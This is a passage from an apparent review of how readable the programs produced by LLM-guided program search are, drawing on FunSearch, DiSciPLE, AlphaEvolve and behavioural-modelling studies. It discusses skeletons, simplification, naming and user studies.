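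Simplifying programs during the search can make them more accurate. In *DiSciPLE*, Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2025) evolved programs that estimate facts about a place, such as its population density, from satellite images. Each program computes several features, such as the area covered by residential buildings, and combines them with a linear formula. After the LLM changes a program, a simplifier deletes any feature whose weight is less than 5% of the largest weight, along with code that no longer affects the result. Adding the simplifier reduced the error from 0.287 to 0.261 on new places near the training regions, and from 0.418 to 0.381 on more distant ones. Mall and colleagues think the LLM does better when the programs it is given don't contain irrelevant features.

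This doesn't contradict the results on animal behaviour, because the DiSciPLE simplifier removes only parts that contribute little, whereas Kasenberg and colleagues accepted less accurate predictions in exchange for simpler programs. Mall and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between runs.

### Skeletons

A skeleton reduces the amount of code people have to understand. FunSearch's skeleton guarantees a valid cap set, so a reader of the priority function only has to work out why its order works well. But programs can be readable without a skeleton, as AlphaDev's sorting routine and Lion were.

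People also can't judge a priority function without its skeleton. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, point out that the same function may be good with one skeleton and bad with another. They tested this on a geometric puzzle, which is to choose as many points as possible from a square grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Three evenly spaced points on a line also count as one. They wrote four skeletons for their own version of FunSearch:

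- The basic skeleton added points in order of priority and skipped any that completed a triangle.
- A symmetric skeleton did the same with groups of points that mirror each other.
- A third skeleton started with the full grid and removed points in order of priority until no triangles remained.
- A fourth asked the evolved function to suggest each new point after seeing those already chosen.

The basic skeleton did better with evolved priorities than with random ones, even on grids much larger than those used in the search. Evolved functions for removing points did worse on average than random removal, even though removing points seems like the same problem in reverse. One left only eight points on a 32 × 32 grid, where 56 are possible. Functions that were given the chosen points as input did worse than the basic ones, despite having more information. Ellenberg and colleagues found this surprising,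 since a chess program that ranked all its moves before the game would play very badly.

The symmetric skeleton helped on most grid sizes:

| Side of the grid | 13 | 16 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 27 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic skeleton | 20 | 26 | 34 | 36 | 40 | 40 | 46 |
| Symmetric skeletons | 22 | 28 | 36 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 52 |
| Best known | 22 | 28 | 36 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 56 |

A symmetric skeleton can't build an asymmetric set, however, so it would miss the best answer wherever that answer is asymmetric.

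Putting a pattern in the skeleton can also hide it from readers. The FunSearch team found the symmetry of I(12,7) in the evolved code because the original skeleton didn't impose it. They then moved the symmetry into a new skeleton, so later functions didn't need to include it. Someone who reads only the function for the 43,596 vectors can't tell that the set is symmetric within each group of three positions.

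People can also sometimes understand a priority function without reading its code. On a grid, the function gives every point a number, so Ellenberg and colleagues could draw the priorities as a heatmap. The evolved functions almost always preferred points near the edge. This makes sense because points that are far apart can have many different distances between them, so two sides of a triangle are less likely to be equal. The researchers call this obvious in hindsight but say they hadn't thought of it until they saw what machine searches produced.

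They then tested this explanation with a simple rule that ranks points by their distance from the centre. It did better than a random order but slightly worse than the best evolved function, which suggests that the function uses more than distance from the centre. To look for what else it uses, they joined opposite edges of the grid so that no point was near an edge. Evolved functions still did better than a random order, though by less, and the researchers say they aren't sure why.

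### LLMs and familiar names

People can learn from programs that no LLM helped to write, such as AlphaDev's assembly, the six lines of Lion and the output of Massalin's 1987 superoptimizer. An LLM can also write code that is very hard to understand, as the Weibull rule shows.

An LLM may still make readable programs more likely, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest. The best test would compare programs from an LLM with programs from random mutation on the same problem. The FunSearch team ran both kinds of search but compared only the scores. Ellenberg and colleagues also used only scores to compare seven LLMs, with eight runs of each on three problems. They found little connection between price and performance, and the largest eight-dimensional cap sets in their comparison, with 448 vectors, came from two of the cheapest models.

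An LLM clearly contributes knowledge of what names mean. Mall and colleagues gave meaningless names to the functions that programs could call and removed the descriptions. The computer could run the programs exactly as before, but the search failed. The error rose from 0.26 to 0.84, worse than the 0.67 from guessing the average population density everywhere. When they kept the names but didn't tell the LLM what the programs were supposed to estimate, the error was 0.45.

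People rely on names too, although this experiment measured how well an LLM could search, not how well people could read the results. Kasenberg and colleagues found their simplified programs surprisingly readable, partly because the programs used standard terms from psychology, such as "learning rate" and "perseveration", the tendency to repeat a choice. Halstead effort doesn't capture this, because it would stay the same if every variable had a meaningless name. Names can also mislead readers, as "residual" does in AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule. In the published FunSearch programs, the team chose some of the names, not the LLM.

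### Regular answers and known constructions

People can restate a program simply only if what it does has a simple description. AlphaEvolve's step functions, with their irregular heights, may not have one. But a simple description can exist without being visible in the code. The Weibull rule mostly follows a policy that takes three sentences to state, but its formula gives almost no sign of this. People also usually learn that a simple description exists by finding it, which makes it hard to use its existence to explain why some programs were readable.

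In many of the cases, experts had something familiar to compare the program with. They could compare the sorting routine with a standard sorting network, Lion with AdamW, and the permutations with a pair that the mathematicians already had for eight numbers. This saves work because people only need to explain the differences. The behavioural experiments had the same advantage, since scientists had already designed a good model for each dataset.

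In one of these experiments, monkeys chose between three images, and from time to time a new image replaced one of them. Earlier models included novelty in the reward a monkey expects, giving each new image a bonus that faded as the monkey learned the image's real value. These models were known to underestimate how strongly monkeys prefer new images at first. Eight of the nine evolved programs fixed this by recording novelty separately from expected reward, so the two could change at different rates. A reader who didn't know the earlier models could have understood the code and still missed what was new about it.

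The symmetric admissible sets are the main counterexample. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say they defined these sets themselves, after one of FunSearch's functions gave them the idea. They knew what an admissible set was but had no earlier symmetric construction for comparison. They noticed a pattern in the code itself, which repeatedly used positions four places apart.

### Work after the search

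In most cases, people did a lot of work after the search finished. They cut Lion from 21 statements to six, spent days extracting the working part of the permutations program, and studied the 512 vectors alongside the code. The main exceptions are the OR packing rule, whose strategy is fairly easy to see in the code, and the scheduling rule, which Google seems to use much as AlphaEvolve wrote it.

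Kasenberg and colleagues found that this work matters even when a program looks easy to read. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between four keys and received 1 to 100 points for each choice. When the researchers first read the evolved programs, they thought the chosen key's value moved slightly towards each new reward, as in most existing models. They then used an automatic procedure to simplify parts of the programs and check whether the predictions got worse. They found that the new reward could replace the old value completely. The values of the other keys did change gradually, towards an average of recent rewards.

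The corrected reading led to an unexpected prediction. If someone presses the same key three times and gets 90, 80 and then 60 points, the key's value is now 60, and the 90 and 80 have no effect on it. But those earlier rewards have raised the average towards which the other keys' values drift, making switching more attractive. The latest reward should therefore encourage people to repeat a choice, while earlier ones should encourage them to switch. Standard models predict that all of these rewards encourage repetition. The researchers went back to the data and found the pattern that the evolved programs predicted.

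They found another surprising rule in two of the programs: the tendency to repeat a choice resets as soon as the person chooses something else. If so, a long run of the same choice shouldn't make people more likely to return to it after a break, and the data supported this too. These are good examples of reuse, but the researchers warn that a program can predict behaviour well without working the way a brain does.

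### How representative the cases are

People mostly write about programs that they managed to explain, so the cases above make machine-found programs look more readable than they usually are. In the FunSearch work, for example, Romera-Paredes and colleagues printed 13 evolved functions for mathematical problems. They explained the one for the 512 vectors and the two for I(12,7), which share a symmetry, and made at most a brief remark about each of the others. All 13 were also among the best results of searches that tried huge numbers of programs. Nobody has reported how readable a typical program from such a search is.

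In several cases, the people who explained the programs had also built the search. They knew what the evaluator rewarded and what the skeleton did, and they had an interest in showing that their results were useful. Outsiders have had mixed success in understanding the programs. Holden found a reason for the 512-vector construction, and a separate group worked out what Lion optimizes. But Justine at first misread AlphaDev's sorting code, and Herrmann and Pallez concluded that the Weibull rule wasn't interpretable.

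Very few studies have measured whether people understand these programs. Mall and colleagues call theirs interpretable by design, because readers can see which features a program uses and how much each one matters. They compared their system with a human expert, a doctoral student who spent about an hour and a half writing a program to estimate how much plant material grows in a place. They did not ask the student to explain the evolved program, which was more accurate, with an error of 24.8 compared with the student's 37.7.

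Liang and colleagues came closest to testing readers. They compared EvoMaestro, their system for following and steering a program search, with the standard display of ShinkaEvolve. EvoMaestro groups programs by strategy and includes a chatbot that explains code. Twelve people used both systems for 25 minutes each, on different problems and in varied order. They had to find the most promising programs and describe their strategies. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated EvoMaestro an average of 6.2 for helping them understand the search, compared with 4.7 for the standard display. They also reported a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro.

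The chatbot had the highest average rating of any feature, 6.4. But Liang and colleagues warn that an LLM's explanation can sound plausible and still be wrong. The ratings can't reveal such errors, because they measure how well participants felt they understood the programs. The researchers didn't report whether participants described the strategies correctly. And because the study compared two ways of displaying programs, it can't show which features of the programs themselves made them easier to understand.
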